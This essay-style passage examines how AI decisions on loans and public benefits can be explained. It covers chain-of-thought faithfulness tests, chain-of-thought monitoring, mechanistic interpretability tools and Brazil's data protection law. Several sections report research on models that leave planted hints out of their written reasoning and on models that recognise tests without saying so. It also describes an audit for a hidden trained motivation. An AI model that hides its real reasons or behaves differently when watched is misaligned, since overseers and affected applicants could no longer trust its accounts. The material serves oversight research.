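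Many lenders would keep their boosted trees and use a language model only to word the explanations. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses language models to turn SHAP or LIME values into prose. It warns that fluency makes an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that language models are best at narrating auditable rankings and shouldn't replace the method that produces them. A validator can at least compare a letter written this way with the ranking behind it.

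Public agencies often have an even easier case, because their decisions follow fixed rules that anyone can look up. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested 20 language models on denials from seven rule systems, including US rules on public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. The open model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

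Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would reverse each denial. Among explanations that correctly covered at least one complete reason, 37% cited nothing that the applicant could change to get a different result. On denials with several reasons, the five commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, while the weakest open model did so in 23%. When a denial had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine strongest set-ups fell below 80%.

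The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve, so a law could avoid much of the problem by requiring every independent ground instead of "the main reason". Inspectors would also need to ask whether acting on the explanation would work. A strong language model that Arunkumar used as a judge detected the failures when asked that question, but the judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct.

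### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

When the language model makes the decision itself, there are no published rules or attribution scores to compare its account with. It then matters whether the model wrote the account before or after its answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can affect the decision because each piece of text the model produces can depend on everything before it. A justification written after the answer can't affect the decision, but it may still be accurate, just as a loan officer may correctly recall why she refused someone.

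*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought sometimes has to carry real reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which limits how many computing steps can follow one another before the model produces the next piece of text. A longer sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to.

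A routine loan application is probably one of the easier tasks, and the range of such tasks is growing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

Even a chain of thought written before the answer can misrepresent how the model reached it. Davies and Bearman describe cases in which the prompt has already settled the answer and the chain only rationalises it. In other cases, the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the text doesn't describe that computation.

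### The hint test

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it. Suppose a bank's model approves an application. A tester adds a line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If the model now refuses but its chain of thought mentions only income and debt, the text has left out what changed the decision. The disclosure rate is the share of changed answers for which the text mentions the hint.

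*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. This biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards that letter, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. The models' chain-of-thought explanations never mentioned the ordering, and when the bias led to a wrong answer, they included detailed justifications for it.

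Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted six types of hint in questions from two standard exams for language models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

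Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions without hints, then again with each of the six types of hint. In 10,276 cases, the answer changed to the wrong option the hint suggested. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Type of hint | What Young changed in the prompt | Disclosure rate |
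|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The suggested answer always came first | Too few cases to compare |

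The overall rate was 69.7%, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The weakest results are the most worrying for a bank, because a customer's file could easily contain a senior person's opinion or a record of an earlier refusal, and these resemble the two types of hint that the chains disclosed least often.

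The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for disclosure and possible updates to the model explain the difference. The percentages also depend on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, put the rate for sycophancy hints at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A regulator who set a minimum disclosure rate would therefore also have to specify the hints and the judge.

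Young also compared the chain with the final answer, which is what a customer would normally see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young prompted the models to choose an option, not to explain their choice, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a bank that took its reasons from the final answer would often miss information in the chain.

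Results for the newest commercial models come mostly from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. A bank can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will give it more faithful explanations.

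### Whether explanations predict decisions

Planted hints are a rather artificial test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, mostly of people, and asked questions such as whether an employee would leave soon or whether someone earned over $50,000. An observer, which was another language model, saw one decision and then predicted the decision on a profile that differed in at most two facts. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

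gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanation of its own decision contains some information about how it decides.

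However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 7% for leading models. If that rate carried over to lending, about 700 of every 10,000 refusal letters would be misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

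A bank could send a neutral-sounding reason for a decision based on the applicant's sex. But in the wider results for the income task, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing education raised the risk by about 40%. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have difficulty describing how they weigh the most relevant facts, and are not hiding prejudice.

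Another approach is to check whether a stated reason is true. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models trivia questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and asked what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. The equivalent in lending is a loan refusal letter that cites a missing payslip when the payslip is in the file. An inspector could catch that error without knowing anything about the model.

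Rastogi then added the facts that were actually missing. In one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but the result didn't recur in a second group. So the stated reason sometimes affected the choice, but not reliably. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), also found that faithfulness depended on the model and the dataset. A supplier's good result on medical questions is therefore weak evidence about how faithfully a model explains a bank's refusals.

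*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and different explanations when it runs on the same input twice. A bank could therefore keep asking until it got an explanation its lawyers preferred, and show the applicant only that one. If the bank kept every draft, a supervisor could at least find out.

### Explanation or monitoring

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model explainable. They require the steps to be sound, to affect the answer and to include all the relevant causes, and chains can fail each of these requirements. In one example, a model miscalculated a triangle's longest side as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change, so anyone following the written steps would have reached a different answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not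 Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains even on standard questions with no planted hints, although reasoning models did better. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought nevertheless treat them as a way to interpret the model.

Korbak and colleagues agree that the chains are incomplete, but argue that automated monitors can still check them for signs of misbehaviour, because a model's next actions are often spelled out in them. The two positions are compatible because monitoring and explaining need different levels of reliability. A monitor that catches some misconduct is useful alongside other safeguards, but a letter explaining a refusal has to be correct because it is the only explanation the applicant gets.

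Barez and colleagues' argument implies that a bank can't meet a duty to give reasons just by copying out the model's chain of thought. It needs separate evidence that the stated reasons affected the decision. Korbak and colleagues' argument better supports a duty to keep chains of thought for a supervisor, who could search thousands of them for, say, remarks about applicants' nationality. Such remarks would justify an investigation, but their absence would not show that the bank had done nothing wrong, because models can also reason without writing anything down.

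The chains might become less informative if customers receive them. Korbak and colleagues worry that if users can see the reasoning, developers will face pressure to train it to look safe and avoid legal trouble, so they recommend neither for nor against showing it. A law requiring every applicant to receive the chain would create this pressure.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete, as any short text must be. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were rated faithful on other tests.

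This is a fair criticism of the test, but it may not help a lender. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines US rules on credit refusals, which require the stated reasons to relate only to factors the lender actually scored and forbid leaving out any principal reason. Omitting the branch manager's opinion would therefore violate the rules if it had decided the case, even if everything else in the letter was true. A law that required only general information about the system's logic might allow the omission.

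### What the provider lets a bank see

A bank that rents a model usually can't obtain the original chain of thought. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns it, and the company's current models return no reasoning text by default. A bank can request a summary, but a different model writes it, and the bank can't check it against the original. Several models may also refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning either but offers summaries, according to its developer guide.

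Davies and Bearman give two reasons for this secrecy. Competitors could use the chains to train their own models, and a chain may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded at the developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already received raw chains from developers under agreed terms. The recommendation does not extend to ordinary business customers, so a financial supervisor might be able to read reasoning that the bank itself has never seen.

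The bank can still pass on the model's justification, the provider's summary if it requested one, and its own records of the prompt, the documents and the decision. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, so the bank may have the reasoning in its files without being able to read it. With such a model, the bank could not meet a duty to give applicants the original reasoning. It would have to switch to an open model that it can run itself, which would let it save the full reasoning, though that reasoning might still be unfaithful.

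The bank can still test a stated reason despite this secrecy. If the letter cites an old missed payment, the bank can run the model 20 times with the payment in the file and 20 times without it, then report how often the decision changes. An inspector can repeat the test as long as the provider keeps that version of the model available.

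## Mechanistic interpretability

Rerunning an application without an old missed payment shows whether the payment affects the result, but not how the model uses it. The model might use the payment as a sign of poor budgeting, or as a clue to the applicant's age. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by studying a neural network's internal parts and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Their methods don't apply to boosted trees, which aren't neural networks, but could matter a great deal for a language model that processes hardship letters.

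### From activations to features

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next piece. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers. Interpreting them is harder because most neurons (the units that produce the numbers) respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

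A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. (In "feature attribution" the word means an input, such as income. Here it means a pattern inside the model.)

For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ, zero or more, for every feature i. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the pattern for feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

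L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The sum Σ fᵢ is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Developers usually fix the length of each dᵢ, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths fᵢ and lengthening the patterns dᵢ.

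Suppose one feature of strength 2 leaves an error of 0.6, and adding another of strength 0.5 cuts the error to 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.6 for one feature and 1.45 for two, so the autoencoder uses both. With λ = 1, the losses are 2.6 and 2.7, so it drops the weaker feature. If that feature represented the applicant's nationality, an engineer's choice of λ would have left nationality out of the autoencoder's output.

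A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) therefore explored transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, again using only a few features at a time. Researchers can then trace how one feature affects another.

### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole models at Anthropic. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to all later ones. The transcoder's loss has the same two parts, but the penalty on each feature levels off as the feature gets stronger, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active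 for each piece of text.

To trace an answer, the researchers do roughly the following:

1. They run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
2. They add error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
3. They compute how strongly each active feature pushes each later one. The push is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the pushes it receives.
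4. They discard the connections that matter least to the answer. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group related features by hand and label the groups.

The result is an attribution graph, which assigns credit much as SHAP does, but to steps inside the model as well as to its inputs.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so researchers have to test it on the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step.

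The same kind of intervention could in principle test a loan refusal. If a graph suggested that the model had inferred an applicant's nationality from the wording of a letter, a validator could suppress the features involved in that inference and see whether the decision changed. Deleting a word from the letter would be a cruder test, because other words might support the same inference.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

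In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had got the answer.

| | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate path inside the model | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | Somewhere near 92 |
| Final-digit path inside the model | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |
| The model's own account | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 95 |

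The two internal paths run in parallel, one producing an estimate of about 92 and the other a final digit of 5. They combine to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The final-digit path depends on what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which works like a memorised entry in the addition table. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the final-digit path failed but the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently output 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the final digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model output 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

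The model described a correct way to add, but it had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while it learned to add through a separate process. By the same logic, a model trained on thousands of refusal letters could write a standard one regardless of what had led it to refuse.

Another trace showed the model rationalising. It had been given a target answer, and it worked backwards to make up an intermediate result that would lead there. Tests with planted hints can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, and a trace can sometimes show what the model was doing instead.

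### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer.

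If a bank refused 10,000 applications a year and the same rates held, it would get useful graphs for about 2,500 refusals. Reading them would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, which a few full-time specialists could manage. The other 7,500 applicants are the harder problem, because adding staff would not produce explanations for them. The share without explanations might well be higher, since a hardship letter is much longer than most of the prompts in the study and graphs grow with prompt length. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

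The imitation is also imperfect. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model the error was 11.5%, but replacing the original parts with the transcoder still gave the same next piece of text in only about half of the test cases. The error nodes make up the difference for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious software written in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled text were error nodes, so they couldn't see why the model had refused.

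A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found, in a toy model whose workings were known, that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. The usual sparsity penalties could encourage this. In a lending model, the explanation might then omit a step where the model inferred the applicant's nationality.

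The method also fails in a different way, because it doesn't explain attention. A language model's attention layers determine which earlier text it draws on, and the method takes those selections as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question with three dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that the model chose B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right date. A prompt that ends with "approve or refuse?" could easily have the same problem.

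The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although these can matter. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. In lending, a model might refuse an applicant because something else in the file had switched off a feature for "reliable income". A validator would have to suspect this already to know where to look.

People also make mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", and they noticed the mistake only because addition is simple enough to check every case. Labels such as "financial irresponsibility" would be much harder to check.

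### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A validator who already knows what to look for can use a linear probe, which takes fewer resources. The probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A bank could train one on a thousand letters from applicants whose nationality it knew, to test whether the model's activations contain that information.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests, including ones with disguises that hadn't appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap, and the team made basic research on sparse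 autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. Autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones.

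These tests concern concepts that somebody had already named, but the main appeal of a sparse autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues did use one to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on faulty datasets with simpler methods. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. I would therefore not treat the absence of a nationality feature as evidence that the model ignores nationality.

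A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model's decision depends on it. For example, a model processing a letter in imperfect English may encode the writer's first language without using it. The validator would still need an intervention to test whether the decision depends on that information.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even perfect tools might not give a single explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks whose possible explanations they could list in full. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A person could compute XOR by checking for "at least one" and "not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

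"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" (Méloux et al., 2025) searched every possible subnetwork of a small neural network trained to compute XOR, and found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that computed it perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The paper also took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that matched their steps when internal values were changed. Both procedures matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

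As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow them to one either.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four tasks, which gives some reason to hope that a model with many uses has fewer of them. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

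How much this matters depends on the question. All the perfect circuits reproduce the network's answers on the tested inputs, so within those inputs any of them can show an applicant whether clearing a debt would have reversed the refusal. But a supervisor may need to know whether the model inferred an applicant's nationality in reaching its decision, and on that question the bank's expert and the supervisor's expert could present different circuits that both pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest either judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control the model, or adopting stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

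### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study, instead of graphs. The first model receives a list of activations and describes them in ordinary language. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a good description must contain the information in the activations.

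*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, reports that the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions can reveal user traits that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A lending supervisor might look for something similar, because a bank's model might draw such conclusions about applicants without ever mentioning them in a letter.

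The descriptions can also be false. The training doesn't directly reward truth, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes include invented details. One description of a prompt about a rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring pieces of text and try to confirm them by other methods. A bank that pasted a single description into a refusal letter would be giving the customer an unverified explanation, just as if it had pasted in the model's own justification.

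The computation required is another obstacle. The method generates hundreds of pieces of text for every list of activations it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every word of a long transcript.

### Audits before release

AI laboratories already use these methods to examine their own models. The section on model internals in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and an analysis of overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the company used a sparse autoencoder with features for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", among others. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's results, since Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

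The same audit and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions suggested that the models often recognised tests without mentioning it. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs of this 16% of the time, although the model never wrote it down. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations. If a bank's model recognises an inspector's made-up applications as a test, it may treat real customers differently.

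Anthropic also tested how well the method supports a complete investigation. It trained a model to have a hidden motivation and had an automated auditor try to find it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Even with the autoencoders, it failed in at least 85% of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that when their tracing method reveals no problem, this is only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

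Outsiders are beginning to get access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, and provides for a secure on-site environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

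Most of this work looks for deception, sabotage and similar dangers, so it provides little evidence of how well the methods would explain decisions about individuals. Lindsey and colleagues give a medical example in which Claude reads a patient's details and suggests a follow-up question to narrow down the diagnosis. They found readable intermediate steps, but they had chosen textbook symptoms with one obvious candidate diagnosis, and they present the case only as a proof of concept. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an earlier study that used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in a classifier. That is closer to what a lender or employer would need, though removing a known bias is easier than giving each rejected person the right reason.

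### Who could use these methods today

A regulator could use interpretability tools to investigate a specific suspicion. If complaints suggested that a bank's model treated immigrants unfairly, specialists could train a probe for nationality, look for related features in a sample of refusals and suppress them to see whether decisions changed. A positive result would be good evidence against the bank, but the tools miss too much for a negative result to clear it.

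This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or at least a provider willing to record and alter activations for the regulator. Tracing also requires a trained transcoder. The free program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that already have one, and Neuronpedia hosts work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and others that replicates and extends the method. A regulator could practise on open models now, but for a commercial model it would need the provider's cooperation or a legal right to inspect.

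A validator's options depend on how the bank gets its model. A bank that runs an open model can freely train probes on it and intervene in it. One that rents a model through the provider's interface sees only text, so its validator can do neither. Even with full access, I think a validator should start with probes and repeated runs, which take few resources and are easy for others to reproduce, and turn to attribution graphs when the results are puzzling.

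Mechanistic interpretability gives a bank's applicants little direct help. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes is useless in a letter, and a simplified version depends on which nodes a specialist chose to keep. Applicants could still benefit if a regulator used these methods to check whether the reasons in the bank's letters were generally true.

Transparency rules outside the EU and US do not appear to name sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs or any other mechanistic method, which is probably sensible for now. A law written in 2024 might well have specified sparse autoencoders, a year before Google DeepMind made them a lower priority, and Lindsey and colleagues expect to replace their own method with something significantly different. If the law required a bank to provide an attribution graph for every refusal, the bank would be unable to comply in most cases if the one-in-four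 success rate held. In the remaining cases, the requirement could easily become meaningless, because the bank could choose which parts of the graph to show and the applicant could not test them.

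## Brazil and the right to an explanation of one decision

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of an automated decision and information about the "criteria and procedures" behind it. That phrase leaves open whether a refused loan applicant learns why the bank refused their application or only how the bank assesses applications in general. The law doesn't require any particular method of explanation, such as attribution graphs.

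Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which has passed the Senate, would add an explicit right to an explanation. Quebec, the UK, South Korea and China already have laws, each worded differently. Small differences between them determine whether a bank has to study its model's decision.

### Article 20, clause by clause

The LGPD applies to both companies and public bodies (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, official compiled text, 2018). Article 20 opens with the right to review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect a person's interests, including decisions that define a credit profile. Schlottfeldt's *Revisão de decisão tomada com base em tratamento automatizado* compares the clause with its European counterpart.

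A refused loan qualifies if no employee took part, and so would many smaller decisions, because the clause doesn't require a serious effect. The word "solely" is a bigger obstacle for applicants because the LGPD doesn't define it. A bank whose employee approves the model's refusals in batches of 200 could argue that a human made the decisions.

Paragraph 1 requires the bank to provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures used for the automated decision. Silva and Cruz locate the right to an explanation in this provision, separate from the right to review. Since the text refers to "the" decision, one can read it as requiring an account of the individual case. But a bank can also list its criteria and describe its procedure without working out anything about the applicant.

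The same sentence makes the duty subject to commercial and industrial secrets. It doesn't specify how much a bank may withhold for that reason, or whether the bank must still hand over the rest.

If a bank withholds information as a trade secret, paragraph 2 allows but does not require the national data protection authority (ANPD) to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. The ANPD can do this with existing methods, such as comparing refusal rates between groups or resubmitting applications with one fact changed. But if the bank's model misread closed accounts as arrears equally often in every group, an audit for discrimination could find nothing wrong, and the applicants would still not know why the bank had refused them.

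Paragraph 3 is blank because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. The LGPD, as passed in 2018, guaranteed review by a human, but a provisional measure removed this guarantee before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019 through paragraph 3, which would have let the ANPD adjust the requirement to an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled. Bolsonaro argued that the paragraph would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit, and Congress let the veto stand. Silva and Silva, in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*, point out that the law doesn't expressly state who should carry out the review.

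A bank could therefore "review" a refusal by running the application through the same model again. The small credit model used earlier to illustrate SHAP would give an applicant with high debt and arrears a risk of 0.9 both times, above the bank's limit of 0.6.

An automated review helps when the data were wrong. If the arrears belonged to somebody else with the same name, removing them lowers the risk to 0.5 and the bank approves the loan. An automated review can't help an applicant whose data were right but whose circumstances the model misjudged, because the review would use the same model.

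Maranhão and a co-author argue that the LGPD differs in approach from EU law, partly because of how Brazilian legislators worded the right to review. EU law generally restricts purely automated decisions, while Brazil allows them and lets people object afterwards. The value of the Brazilian right therefore depends heavily on the quality of the review and the information that comes with it.

### What the courts have required

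Brazil had rules on credit scores well before the LGPD. Law 12.414 of 2011, on credit records, entitled consumers to know the main elements and criteria of a risk assessment, subject to business secrecy. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, ruled that companies could score consumers without their consent, but that consumers could ask which personal information went into a score and where that information came from. The court treated the formula and the statistical model as business secrets. In 2015 it summarized the rule on consumers' questions in Súmula 550, a short statement of precedent.

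A bank could comply by writing, "We used your income, your card debt and a record of arrears from a credit bureau." An inspector can compare that sentence with the bank's records, and an applicant can spot an entry that belongs to someone else. Firms can therefore meet this duty, and it is useful. The UK regulator's guidance would call the bank's sentence a data explanation, since it doesn't reveal whether the arrears affected the result.

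A later STJ ruling, in 2016, made it harder to get even this much through the courts. It held that consumers who sue for documents about their score must first have asked the scoring company for them, and must show that the lender refused credit because of the score. Applicants whose refusal letters give no reasons most need these documents, but they may have no way to prove that the score was the cause.

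The STJ applied Article 20 to platform work in June 2024. A ride-hailing company had removed a driver from its app. The court held that the information behind the removal was personal data and that the driver could ask for a review. The company could suspend an account immediately over serious misconduct, but it then had to give the driver reasons and a chance to respond. The driver's appeal still failed.

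Reasons of this kind are often easier to give than reasons for a credit score. If passengers reported that a driver had asked for cash, the company can say so without interpreting a model, and the driver can deny it. But if a fraud-detection model flagged the driver because of a pattern across 400 trips, "you breached our terms" doesn't tell the driver what to dispute. The company would have to identify which trips, or at least which features of them, triggered the flag.

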